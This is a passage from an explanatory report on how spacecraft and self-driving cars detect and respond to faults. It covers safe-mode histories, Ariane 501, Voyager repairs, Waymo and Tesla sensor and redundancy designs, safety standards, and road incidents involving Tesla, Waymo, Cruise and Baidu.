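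Much of that time depends on people. *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, 2019) measures an outage from the moment the event occurs until normal operation resumes. This includes the wait for the next scheduled contact, the investigation, staff delays and the signal's travel time. If engineers contact a craft once a week, an event will go unnoticed for three and a half days on average. Scheduling more contacts would shorten the recorded outage without changing anything on the craft.

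Preventing faults also depends a lot on people. Two of Cassini's six events came from operators' mistakes in the command sequence, such as a missing pointing instruction. One came from an overly sensitive attitude-control setting, one from a slight misalignment between two star trackers, and two from cosmic rays. None came from worn-out parts, so better hardware alone would have prevented few of them.

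Later work mostly reuses Imken's data. Laipert (2025), in *Optimizing Low-Thrust Trajectories for Multiple Missed Thrust Events*, used them to calculate that a craft on a one-year flight has roughly a 50% chance of more than one outage and a 10% chance of more than three. Outages matter most for electric engines, because they push so gently that they have to run for weeks or months, and safe mode switches them off. A four-day outage at a critical point in the Dawn probe's approach to the dwarf planet Ceres delayed its arrival in its first science orbit by 26 days.

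Karn and Wentzel-Long (2026), in *A Missed Thrust Framework for Low-Thrust Spiral Trajectories to the NRHO*, point out that only two of the 21 craft, Dawn and Deep Space 1, used electric engines, and only one orbited the Moon. Pujari's list of missions instead marks Dawn and Deep Impact as the electric craft, although Pujari writes in the text that Deep Space 1 had electric engines. If the analysis used the list as it stands, any difference it found for electric craft is based on Dawn and one craft without electric engines. Karn and Wentzel-Long also cite two recent losses of thrust. A propellant system fault stopped the Psyche probe's engines for a long period, and another loss of thrust delayed the European probe BepiColombo's arrival at Mercury by 11 months.

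Safe-mode records also contain more information about craft that recovered than about craft that didn't, because a table of recovery times leaves out any event from which the craft never recovered. Mars Global Surveyor, one of Imken's 21 craft, had such an event in November 2006, when NASA lost it. NASA's investigators concluded that a faulty command sent months earlier had eventually led the craft to enter safe mode with one battery facing the Sun, which was the wrong orientation for the fault it had. The power software probably treated the battery's heat as a sign of overcharging and reduced the charging current, and the batteries ran down.

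### Ariane 501 and Mars Polar Lander

The first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket, Ariane 501, ended after about 40 seconds in June 1996. The rocket had two inertial reference units, which measure its motion. The second was a backup, with the same hardware and software as the first. According to the inquiry board chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, both failed when converting a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The number was too large because Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, for which engineers had written the software.

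A calculation needed only before lift-off caused both units to shut down within a tenth of a second of each other. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that didn't exist, and the rocket broke up.

The units' self-monitoring worked in the narrow sense that it detected the error. The board blamed the response, which was to shut down the unit and rely on the spare. That makes sense for a random hardware fault, but not for a design mistake that both units share. Continuing to send an approximate value would probably have saved the rocket.

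NASA lost Mars Polar Lander in December 1999, apparently because the lander acted on a false signal. Sensors in its three legs were supposed to detect touchdown so that the software could switch off the engines. JPL's review board found in tests that the unfolding of the legs, about 1,500 metres above the ground, could jolt the sensors. The software stored the resulting signal as a touchdown. When it began using the touchdown signals at 40 metres, it probably read the stored one and switched off the engines immediately. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

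The software had a persistence check, which required two consecutive readings 10 milliseconds apart. But the false signals in the tests lasted up to about 33 milliseconds, long enough to pass. A longer check might have rejected them, and a comparison with the lander's estimated height would have rejected them too, since a craft more than a kilometre above the ground can't have landed. Clearing the stored signal at 40 metres would have been simpler than either.

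The lander sent no data during its descent, so the board could only call this the most probable cause. Investigators could be more certain about Ariane 501 because it sent data until it broke up and they recovered its reference units from the ground, not because its fault was less complicated.

### Recovering Spirit and protecting Curiosity's wheels

NASA's Spirit rover nearly failed in January 2004 because it kept restarting. Its flash memory had accumulated many files, including some from the flight to Mars, and the software needed more working memory to keep track of them than it had. Each time the computer ran out of memory, it restarted and tried to load the same list of files, which made it run out again. It restarted more than 60 times. The rover also failed to shut down at night as planned, which drained the batteries.

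Restarting is a good response to a temporary fault, but each of Spirit's restarts recreated the error. Engineers ended the loop by commanding the rover to start without its flash memory. The fault protection had kept the rover responsive enough to receive that command, but couldn't have ended the loop by itself. Engineers then deleted files and corrected the problem, and Spirit returned to work after about two weeks and operated until 2010. Its twin, Opportunity, had the same software and the same weakness, but it had landed three weeks later, and engineers could manage its files before they caused trouble.

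A spare computer made a similar recovery easier for Curiosity, a larger rover. After a memory fault in one of its two main computers in February 2013, engineers switched the rover to the other. They switched it back in 2018, when the second computer developed a memory problem. The first had been repaired by then, so anyone simply counting failed units would have wrongly treated it as lost.

Curiosity has no spare wheels, and its aluminium wheels are about 0.75 millimetres thick between the raised treads. In 2013 engineers noticed that sharp rocks were making holes in them faster than expected. The rover has no sensor that measures this damage directly, so it photographs its wheels at intervals and people on Earth examine the pictures.

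Engineers responded by choosing smoother routes, and in 2017 they added software that adjusts the speed of each wheel as it climbs over a rock, so that the other wheels push it against the rock with less force. JPL also wore out wheels on Earth, and estimated that a wheel has used about 60% of its life once three of its treads have broken. People, rather than the rover, calculated this estimate of remaining useful life and used it to plan the rover's route.

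### Repairing Voyager from Earth

NASA launched the two Voyager probes in 1977 for a mission of about five years. They are still working in 2026, partly because engineers have repeatedly found repairs the designers never planned. In November 2023, Voyager 1 began sending unreadable data. Engineers traced the problem to a failed chip that held about 3% of one computer's memory. No free area was large enough for all the lost code, so they divided it, stored the pieces in different places and corrected the references between them. Voyager 1 began sending readable data again in April 2024.

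Voyager 1 uses roll thrusters to keep its antenna pointed at Earth. Two heaters for the main roll thrusters stopped working in 2004, and the team relied on the backup thrusters for the next 20 years. By 2025 residue was clogging the backups. Live Science's *'Yet another miracle save'* describes how an engineer suspected that the heaters weren't broken and that a disturbance had moved a switch to the wrong position. The team could test this only with the main thrusters switched on. If the craft had drifted too far during the test, its fault-protection software would have fired them automatically, and firing them cold risked an explosion. The team sent the commands on 20 March 2025 and learned about two days later that the heaters were working.

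Voyager's declining power is a different kind of problem because nobody can repair it. NASA JPL's *NASA's Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* says that each probe loses about 4 watts a year as its plutonium decays. In April 2026 engineers switched off an instrument on Voyager 1 that had measured charged particles for almost 49 years. That left the probe with two working instruments, according to its mission manager, quoted in Strickland's *Voyager 1 has little time left in interstellar space* (2026). The science and engineering teams had agreed years earlier on the order in which to switch equipment off, according to *NASA Powers Down Voyager 1 Instrument to Extend Life of Interstellar Spacecraft* (2026), a NASA release in Clarksville Online.

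In September the team replaced three devices that help keep Voyager 1 warm with alternatives that use less power. It had to switch all three at once, because only the full set would save power and still distribute heat properly. Without this change, the team would have had to switch off another instrument as early as summer 2027. The probe is worth keeping running for the measurements it sends, and people decide which of its functions to give up.

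On 18 and 19 October 2026, NASA's antennas detected no signal from Voyager 1. The signal returned on 20 October, before engineers had sent any commands to fix the problem. Engineers have since found that one group of thrusters had gone offline and the backups had turned on. The craft's fault protection makes this switch automatically when it detects a problem with the active thrusters. Engineers are still investigating what caused the loss of contact.

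## How self-driving cars are built to keep control after a fault

A spacecraft in safe mode can wait days for help, but a car in traffic may have only about a second to respond to a fault. Suppose a car takes a bend with a radius of 500 metres at 30 metres per second, with 0.9 metres between it and each edge of its lane. If the steering motor cuts out and the wheels straighten, the car leaves its lane after one second. Something has to detect the fault and take over the steering before then.

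In an ordinary car, the driver keeps control after a fault. Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020) point out in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* that a person can still physically steer or brake when an assistance system fails. On the standard scale of automation, a level 2 car steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the driver may look away but has to take over on request. At level 4, the car must reach a minimal risk condition without human help, so its designers have to provide a second way to steer, brake and watch the road.

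A level 3 car still needs some of this equipment, because a driver who has looked away takes time to respond. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers level 3 lane keeping, generally gives the driver at least ten seconds before the car begins stopping by itself. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 300 metres in that time.

Waymo tested a level 3 motorway system in 2012. According to Waymo, drivers trusted it too much and didn't watch the road carefully enough to take over safely. The company gives no figures for this test, but cites this problem as an important reason for building level 4 cars instead.

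### What backs up each part of a Waymo car

Waymo describes its backups in most detail for the Chrysler minivans it ran in 2020, whose software made thousands of fault checks per second:

| What fails | What detects it | What takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Main computer | Second computer, always running | Second computer, which stops the car |
| Main brakes | Fault checks | A complete second braking system |
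| One steering motor | Fault checks | Another motor with its own controller and power supply |
| One power source | Fault checks | An independent power source |
| One data connection for vehicle control | Fault checks | A duplicate connection, which lets the car pull over |
| One inertial unit, which tracks the car's motion | The other unit, by comparison | The other unit |
| Main software misses an object ahead or behind | Independent collision-avoidance systems | The same systems, which slow or stop the car |

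The second braking system needs working power and a connection to a computer. If both braking systems ran on one battery, a battery failure would disable both. This is why Waymo also duplicates the power and data connections.

If the two inertial units disagree, the car needs other evidence to tell which one is faulty. Waymo combines their readings with wheel speeds, maps, GPS, lidar and radar, any of which could in principle help identify the faulty unit. The company doesn't explain how its software chooses between the two units.

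Waymo has changed the computer's backup the most. Waymo (2016) described a second computer whose only job was to monitor the main one and, if necessary, pull the car over or stop it, avoiding places such as the middle of an intersection. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) compares the current computer to "two independent engines". The two parts normally work as one unit, and if one develops a fault, the other takes over.

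Sharing the work uses the second half on every trip, and it may let the car do more than stop after a fault. But the remaining half needs enough capacity to drive safely alone. If each half normally ran at 80% of its capacity, the full workload would be 160% of what one half could handle, and the software would have to drop some tasks. Waymo doesn't specify how much work each half normally does or which functions remain after a fault.

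The change could also make common-cause failures more likely. A computer that only has to stop the car can run simpler, separate software, as the Space Shuttle's backup did, but two halves running the same driving software would have the same bugs. The computer also uses the car's liquid cooling system, so a coolant leak might overheat both halves unless each has separate cooling. Webb and colleagues mention that earlier cars had added redundancy in their cooling. An undated page on Waymo's website still lists a second computer that stops the car, but the page also describes the older Jaguar cars, so it may not apply to the new design.

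According to Waymo (2024), its newest cars have 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars with overlapping views. The older Jaguars have 29 cameras. Waymo attributes the reduction to sharper cameras, but with fewer of them, losing one can remove a larger part of the view. Short-range lidars cover some of the same areas as the cameras. Lidar can detect a pedestrian beside the car when a camera can't, but it can't detect the colour of a traffic light, so another camera has to do that.

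Unlike these backups, sensor cleaning removes the fault, so the car keeps its spare sensor. In addition to the wipers, air jets and heaters, Waymo describes shaping the natural airflow around the sensors to help keep them clean.

These are all Waymo's claims about its own cars. Webb and colleagues describe tests of the brakes and steering on laboratory rigs and closed courses, but give no results, such as how often a backup took over successfully or how quickly. The Next Web's *Waymo built its own robotaxi chip and published its supplier list* says that the company discloses very little about its hardware. Waymo's own safety committees also decide whether a car is ready, using twelve criteria listed in the company's *Safe to Deploy*. The design seems sensible, but outsiders can't calculate its coverage from what Waymo has published.

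### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensors

Tesla designs its cars to drive with cameras and without lidar, and it began removing radar from new cars in 2021. Its Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, as CBT News reports, so a passenger can't take over if the driving software fails.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that people drive by sight on roads designed for human eyes, and that lidar is an expensive addition. In August 2025 he argued on X that lidar and radar make a car less safe, because their readings can conflict with the cameras' and the software then has to choose between them. Waymo takes the opposite view, and in *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) one of its executives calls lidar and radar important to safety "under all conditions".

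Musk is right that a second sensor can cause trouble. Suppose a camera misses one obstacle in 1,000 and a radar misses one in 100, independently. If the car brakes whenever either detects something, it misses only one obstacle in 100,000. But if the camera falsely reports an obstacle once every 10,000 kilometres and the radar once every 1,000, the car brakes unnecessarily eleven times as often as it would with the camera alone. Requiring both sensors to agree would nearly eliminate the false alarms, but the car would then miss about one obstacle in 91.

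This is a good argument against combining a poor radar with a crude rule, but a weaker one against lidar and radar in general, because software can adjust how much weight it gives each sensor to suit the conditions, such as relying less on cameras in fog. Disagreement between sensors is also useful evidence that something is wrong. Removing the radar eliminates the disagreement but leaves the camera's mistakes in place and makes them harder to detect.

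Musk also claimed that Waymo's cars couldn't drive on motorways because their sensors disagreed. The cars now drive on what Waymo calls an expanding network of freeways. His cost argument has also weakened, since Waymo reports that lidar prices have fallen significantly over the past five years. A car without lidar is still simpler to build, though.

A camera-only car can still have spare computers, brakes and cameras, but fog or low sun can affect several cameras at once. The car then depends heavily on software to detect the poor visibility and slow it down in time. US safety investigators have questioned how well Tesla's software does this.

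### Slowing, pulling over and stopping in the lane

After a fault, a driverless car should choose the least dangerous response still available. Webb and colleagues describe weighing the risks of continuing, pulling off the road and stopping in place, based on how serious the fault is and what surrounding traffic is doing.

If the remaining equipment is good enough, the car can continue. Suppose one of two steering motors fails, and each motor fails on average once in 100,000 hours. The chance that the other fails during the last ten minutes of the trip is about 1 in 600,000. Over another 15 hours of work, it would be about 1 in 6,700. So it makes sense to finish the trip and then repair the car, provided the first fault doesn't make the second more likely.

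A car with a shorter view can slow down. To stop within its sensing range $d$, it needs a speed $v$ that satisfies

$$v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d$$

where $t_r$ is the reaction time and $a$ is the braking deceleration. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, a range of 50 metres allows 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres per hour. If fog or dirt halves the range, the limit falls to about 49 kilometres per hour. On a slippery road $a$ is smaller, so the car has to slow down even if its sensors are working perfectly. Waymo describes software that reduces speed and adjusts braking when it detects poor grip.

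An operator can also restrict where and when its cars drive. Waymo states in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, that its cars tend to slow down as fog or rain gets heavier and that it may restrict service by time, road or weather. Its cars may not drive without a human driver when snow or ice is widespread on the road. If conditions change during a trip, Waymo's software is designed to stop the car safely until they improve.

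To pull over, the car needs working steering and enough sensors to find a suitable place. Waymo says its software chooses a place based on factors including open kerb space, nearby road users, the type of road, parking law and likely congestion. Waymo uses the same approach when a passenger presses the "Pull over" button, so the equipment that gets the car out of traffic after a fault also helps people stop it on purpose.

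If the main systems fail completely, simpler computers apply the brakes, and the car may stop in its lane. Stopping there is the last resort because other traffic could hit the car from behind. Staff can then send help or advise the software by radio, but Webb and colleagues state that staff don't drive the car remotely. The car therefore doesn't need a radio connection to stop safely, although people may need to move it afterwards.

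### How ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 divide the problem

Under ISO 26262, engineers give each hazard a safety grade from A to D, with D the strictest. The grade depends on how severe an injury could be (1 to 3), how often the car is in the relevant situation (1 to 4), and how hard it would be for people to avoid the harm (1 to 3). The standard assigns the grade from a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result: a total of 7 is grade A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D.

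Removing the driver can raise a fault's grade. Suppose a steering fault scores 3 for severity and 4 for exposure. It scores 2 for control because most drivers could correct it. The total is 9, or grade C. If nobody in the car can steer, the control score rises to 3 and the fault becomes grade D.

Engineers can divide a strict requirement between two independent channels, as long as each channel can meet the requirement alone. A grade D braking requirement can become two grade B requirements, one for each braking system, or a C and an A, or a D and one that calls only for ordinary quality standards. If ordinary quality counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the two parts always add up to the original grade.

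This makes each channel easier to develop, but only if the channels are independent. Two grade B braking systems that share a battery don't provide grade D protection. The standard therefore requires an analysis of shared causes of failure, which the beta-factor model represents with a single number.

Dividing the requirement also doesn't relax the hardware targets for the whole function. For grade D, the usual limit is one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. Faults that could cause harm on their own and that the safety mechanisms don't catch may make up at most 1% of the hardware's failure rate. Another target limits hidden faults, such as a failed backup that nobody has noticed.

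None of this helps if every part works but a camera can't pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO 21448 covers such cases, sorting driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the designers know about them. Engineers can deal with a known hazard by improving the sensor, adding another kind or limiting where the car drives, as Waymo does by restricting driving in snow and ice.

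Unknown hazards are harder to handle because engineers first have to find them, usually by driving and simulation. If a fleet covers 300 million kilometres without a particular kind of accident, the true rate of that accident is probably below one per 100 million kilometres, at 95% confidence. That conclusion assumes that the roads, weather and software stay the same, so a new city or a major software update weakens it.

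### What the rules require of the fallback

In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The vehicle-rules database GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists one of them, UN Regulation No. 185, as covering cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. Negotiators were still amending the regulation's fallback requirements shortly before the vote.

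A parallel text, the Global Technical Regulation, doesn't bind manufacturers directly, because each participating country has to implement it through its own rules, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It calls for a safety management system, a documented case that the car can drive safely, and monitoring after the car enters service, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Manufacturers also have to validate the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads.

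The April draft of the rules required manufacturers to report a car that failed to reach its fallback state when necessary, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place, and it didn't define an unsafe place. SAE, the engineering body that defines the levels of automation, pointed this out in a comment recorded by GlobalAutoRegs. A car that stopped just beyond a blind bend could have counted as a success, so a count of failed fallbacks would have been a poor measure of safety.

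National and state rules also leave room for judgement. California's, which Waymo quotes, define the minimal risk condition as a "low-risk operating condition" that the car resorts to when the automated system fails or a driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. They don't specify where the car should stop. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving is more specific, requiring the car to switch on its hazard lights after a technical fault and stop in the safest place it can. A technical supervisor or a passenger must also be able to deactivate the driving system at any time, and the car must then bring itself to a minimal-risk state, so the law treats keeping control after a fault and obeying an order to stop as parts of the same design.

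### Tests with deliberate faults

To find out how driving software responds to a fault, researchers can corrupt a value inside it on purpose. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-Based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, did this in simulation with software from Nvidia and Baidu. They measured safety as the distance the car could travel without hitting anything, minus the distance it needed to stop:

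$$\delta = d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\text{stop}}$$

A fault is safety-critical if it reduces the margin $\delta$ to zero or below. Most faults don't, because the software recalculates its commands many times a second and soon replaces a wrong value. Jha and colleagues injected faults at random for several weeks and found none that were safety-critical. They then used a probabilistic model to predict which combinations of fault and traffic would reduce $\delta$ most, and found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours.

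A long series of harmless random faults is therefore weak evidence that a car is safe. A false acceleration command may be harmless on an empty road but cause a crash behind a braking lorry, so the tests must include situations where the safety margin is already small. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, the 2025 study of overexposed cameras and saturated lidar, also searched for harmful combinations in simulation. Its experiments used Baidu's Apollo software and included checks on a real car.

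Other tests measure only how well the software detects objects. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, took recorded images from six cameras around a car and added eight kinds of damage at three levels of severity. They scored detectors from 0 to 1 on how accurately they found objects and estimated properties such as position and speed. DETR3D, a research detector that uses only cameras, had these average scores:

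| Camera images | Score |
|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.42 |
| Too bright | 0.40 |
| Fog | 0.39 |
| Some cameras lost | 0.29 |
| Dark | 0.28 |
| Some frames lost | 0.26 |
| Snow | 0.19 |

Snow cut the score by more than half, while artificial fog and added brightness had little effect. Real fog can still be a danger to a camera-only car because it can hide distant objects completely. The brightness test lightened the whole image, which is different from low sun shining straight into a lens.

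Xie and colleagues also tested detectors that combine cameras with lidar. These worked much better without the cameras than without most of the lidar data. The sensors overlapped, but the software had learned to rely mainly on the lidar. Designers who want either sensor to cover for the other therefore have to train and test the software with each one missing.

An earlier comparison supports using several kinds of sensors. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) tested 24 detectors on 27 kinds of corrupted sensor data. Detectors that combined cameras and lidar were generally more robust, while those that used only cameras were extremely vulnerable to corrupted images. But these were research detectors that mostly judged one moment at a time. A complete driving system can also track objects over time and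 slow down when its view is poor, so the results don't show how often a Tesla or a Waymo would crash in the same conditions.

Testing a car's mechanical backups would be simpler. On a closed track, an independent laboratory could disable a steering motor while the car rounds a bend, or cut power to one half of the computer, then measure how long the backup took to respond and where the car stopped. The track tests in the new UN rules would suit this well, if regulators choose the faults and publish the results.

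## What road incidents show about self-monitoring in cars

Carmakers publish few results from tests of their fault handling, so much of the public evidence comes from failures on the road. To handle a problem safely, a car has to detect it, respond strongly enough, and stop somewhere that doesn't create a new danger. It also has to do this when many other cars have the same problem at once. Incidents since 2023 include failures of each kind.

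### Tesla's late warnings in glare and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. The driver is the backup, so the car has to detect when glare or dust blinds its cameras and warn the driver in time to take over. In October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating whether FSD does this.

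By March 2026 the investigation covered nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first phase, reports that in the crashes it reviewed, the software either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

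An alert two seconds before a collision is nearly useless. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second approaches a stationary lorry, and the driver takes 2.5 seconds to look up and brake. The car covers 75 metres in that time and needs another 90 to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. To prevent a collision, the alert must therefore come at least 165 metres before the lorry, which is 5.5 seconds away at the car's initial speed. With only two seconds' warning, the car hits the lorry at full speed because the driver has not yet started to brake.

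The software often missed both the vehicle and its own poor view, probably because it uses the same cameras to detect both. Strong glare should be fairly easy to recognise, since it washes out part of the image. Thin dust or fog is harder because it can leave an image that looks like an empty road. Radar could reveal the mistake by detecting the vehicle the cameras missed, but Tesla introduced its degradation detection as part of its move away from radar.

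Tesla began developing an update to this software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash that had happened the previous November. The timing suggests that the crash prompted the update but doesn't prove it. Tesla found in its own analysis that the update, had it been installed, may have affected three of the nine crashes. If so, it would probably have made no difference in the other six, and even the three affected crashes might still have happened, with only a slightly earlier warning.

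In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the degradation glare causes. Even if this is true, it would not solve the problem of fog or dust, which can stop light from a distant car from reaching the camera.

NHTSA then upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which it must do before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. In the document opening the analysis, NHTSA estimates that it covers 3,203,754 vehicles, which is the number equipped with FSD, not the number known to have failed. NHTSA also raises concerns about both the original and updated versions of Tesla's degradation detection, and adds six recent incidents to examine.

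### What the regulator has asked Tesla

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 questions, asks Tesla how many times each version of its poor-visibility detector was right, raised a false alarm or missed a real problem. The nine crashes alone can't show how often the detector is right. The letter also asks how much time passes between an obscured area coming into view, the software recognising it, the alert to the driver and the handover of control. Those intervals would show whether the delay comes from slow detection or from a decision to wait before warning the driver.

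Some of NHTSA's questions suggest that Tesla may have accepted weaker warnings to avoid annoying drivers. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA wants the reasons for this and any tests of how it affected drivers' responses. It also asks about changes Tesla made to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking, and whether these made the software miss more real problems. This trade-off is hard to avoid with any detector, but removing the chime makes even a correct detection less likely to reach a driver who is looking elsewhere.

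NHTSA also considers an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us" relevant to how well the company understood the limits of cameras. The title is suggestive but doesn't show what the document concluded.

Drivers' expectations matter too, because a driver who believes the car can handle fog has less reason to watch for it. In its letter, NHTSA lists public statements by Tesla and Elon Musk and asks whether they are accurate. In one, Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post saying that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Based on the circumstances of the nine crashes, NHTSA says drivers may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD or that they had to intervene.

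Tesla had until 12 August to answer NHTSA's questions. The agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those about individual crashes, driver alerts and false alarms. The investigation was still open in October, and by early December NHTSA had not announced a recall or a decision to close it.

A car that relies on its driver also has to monitor the driver. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends (2026) notes that investigators had not independently confirmed that FSD was active, and nobody had established that poor visibility played a part. It also reports that, according to Tesla's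 manual, the cabin camera doesn't monitor the driver in poor light or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. If the driver's account is true, a better warning about glare or fog wouldn't have been enough unless it also woke him.

### Waymo's cars in floodwater

Detecting a hazard doesn't help much if the car responds too weakly. In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 driverless cars because their software could let them slow down for floodwater and then drive into it. In one case the water swept an empty car into a creek.

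Slowing down helps when the view is short or the road is slippery, but it doesn't solve the problem of deep water. A car floats when it displaces its own weight in water. If it weighs 2,200 kilograms and its underside covers 8 square metres, that happens when the water reaches about 28 centimetres above the underside:

$$h = \frac{2200}{1000 \times 8} \approx 0.28\ \text{metres}$$

Speed doesn't appear in the formula. A current can also move the car before it floats, because the rising water takes weight off the tyres and reduces their grip. Working brakes and steering are then of little use, and a second braking system doesn't help because it acts through the same tyres.

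The car therefore has to decide whether to enter the water before it gets there. This is difficult because cameras and lidar can detect the water's surface but not its depth. A car with a detailed map could estimate the depth by comparing the height of the surface with the mapped height of the road, provided the flood hasn't washed the road away. If it can't estimate the depth, it should stop short of the water or turn round. It will sometimes stop for a harmless puddle, but delaying a few trips is better than letting cars end up in creeks.

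Floodwater is the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 covers. Nothing in the car was broken, so no residual from the motors or brakes would have revealed the danger in time. Waymo can also reduce the danger without improving the car's decision-making, by suspending service in areas where flooding is likely.

### How a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian

A car can also detect a problem and act decisively, but in the wrong way. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but still hit her. It stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it, dragging her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

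Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the car's software had detected the collision but misclassified it as an impact to the side of the car. Pulling over after a minor sideswipe is sensible because it gets the car out of traffic, but it is extremely dangerous when somebody is under the car.

The software needed to account for the chance that it was wrong. Suppose that staying in the lane after a collision carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious injury, because another vehicle may hit the car from behind. Suppose also that pulling over would certainly cause a serious injury if somebody were underneath the car, and would otherwise be harmless. Pulling over is then safer only if the chance that somebody is underneath is below 1 in 1,000. When the car has hit a pedestrian and can no longer detect them, the chance is much higher.

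According to Exponent, one of the car's cameras had the woman's legs in view after the impact, but the software didn't keep track of her. A consistency check over time, like the one Antonante and colleagues proposed for pedestrians who vanish from view, might have flagged her disappearance as a reason to stay still. The car could also have waited for a staff member to look at the camera images before moving.

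Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change how their software responds after a collision. The update was meant to keep the car stationary in a crash like this one. California had already suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

The crash is strong evidence that a roadside stop is not always the safest choice. A fallback manoeuvre moves the car just after something has gone wrong, when the car's perception of its surroundings is least reliable.

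### Stopped cars in a San Francisco blackout

The Tesla and Cruise crashes each involved one automated car. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across part of the city, and many of Waymo's cars stopped in intersections and traffic lanes. Some blocked other Waymo cars.

In a statement quoted in Bryant Walker Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Waymo said that its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 such lights that Saturday. But the software sometimes sends staff a request to confirm its decision. The blackout caused so many of these requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited in the road for replies.

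A backlog can grow quickly when cars request help faster than staff can answer. Suppose 50 people each take 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 100 a minute. If 60 requests arrive a minute, waits are rarely long. If a blackout raises this to 150, the queue grows by 50 a minute. After 20 minutes, 1,000 requests are waiting, and a car that asks for help now waits ten minutes. Even if requests then fall back to 60 a minute, clearing the queue takes another 25 minutes.

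Stopped cars can make this worse by blocking others, which then need help too. Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suggests that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could make delays grow much longer than a staff shortage alone would. He also points out that staff may need to free particular cars first to clear a jam, which is difficult if the software treats each car separately. Someone who answers requests strictly in order might spend several minutes helping cars that can't move until the one in front does.

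Before Waymo published its statement, Smith considered whether the power cut had disabled the mobile network or the cars had rejected everything that staff suggested. Waymo's account makes the backlog the most likely explanation for at least some of the stops, but it is self-reported and omits how many cars stopped and how long they waited.

The remote staff were a shared backup for the cars. A team that can easily help a few cars offers much less protection when a single event leaves hundreds needing help at once. Unlike adding independent spares, adding cars with the same software makes this problem larger. Waymo could hire more staff, but a bigger blackout could overwhelm a bigger team, so it would be better for the cars to need less help at dark traffic lights.

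### The halt in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless cars run by the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped in Wuhan. They almost certainly stopped because of something they shared, rather than because of separate faults. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down on a given day, one car a day would break down on average, and the chance of 100 breaking down on the same day would be practically zero.

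The number of cars that stopped isn't enough to identify the cause. A faulty software update, a failed central server or a lost data connection could have stopped them, and each would need a different remedy. If the cars stopped because they lost contact with a server, they depended on it more than a car with its own driving software should. If an update was responsible, Baidu could limit the damage next time by installing updates on a few cars first.

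It's also unclear whether the cars stopped because of an error in their software or as a correct response to a serious fault. If every car had lost a function it needed to drive safely, stopping would have been correct, and the failure would have been that one fault could disable them all. Testing a single car would not reveal that problem.

China responded by freezing permits for driverless cars, and later resumed issuing them. The freeze was a sensible precaution while the cause was uncertain, because other operators' fleets could have had a similar weakness. Resuming permits doesn't by itself show that anyone has fixed that weakness.

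### Does a stop in a live lane count as safe?

The stoppages revived a dispute about the minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of automation, lets a car reach this condition by stopping in its current path, so a stop in a live lane can qualify.

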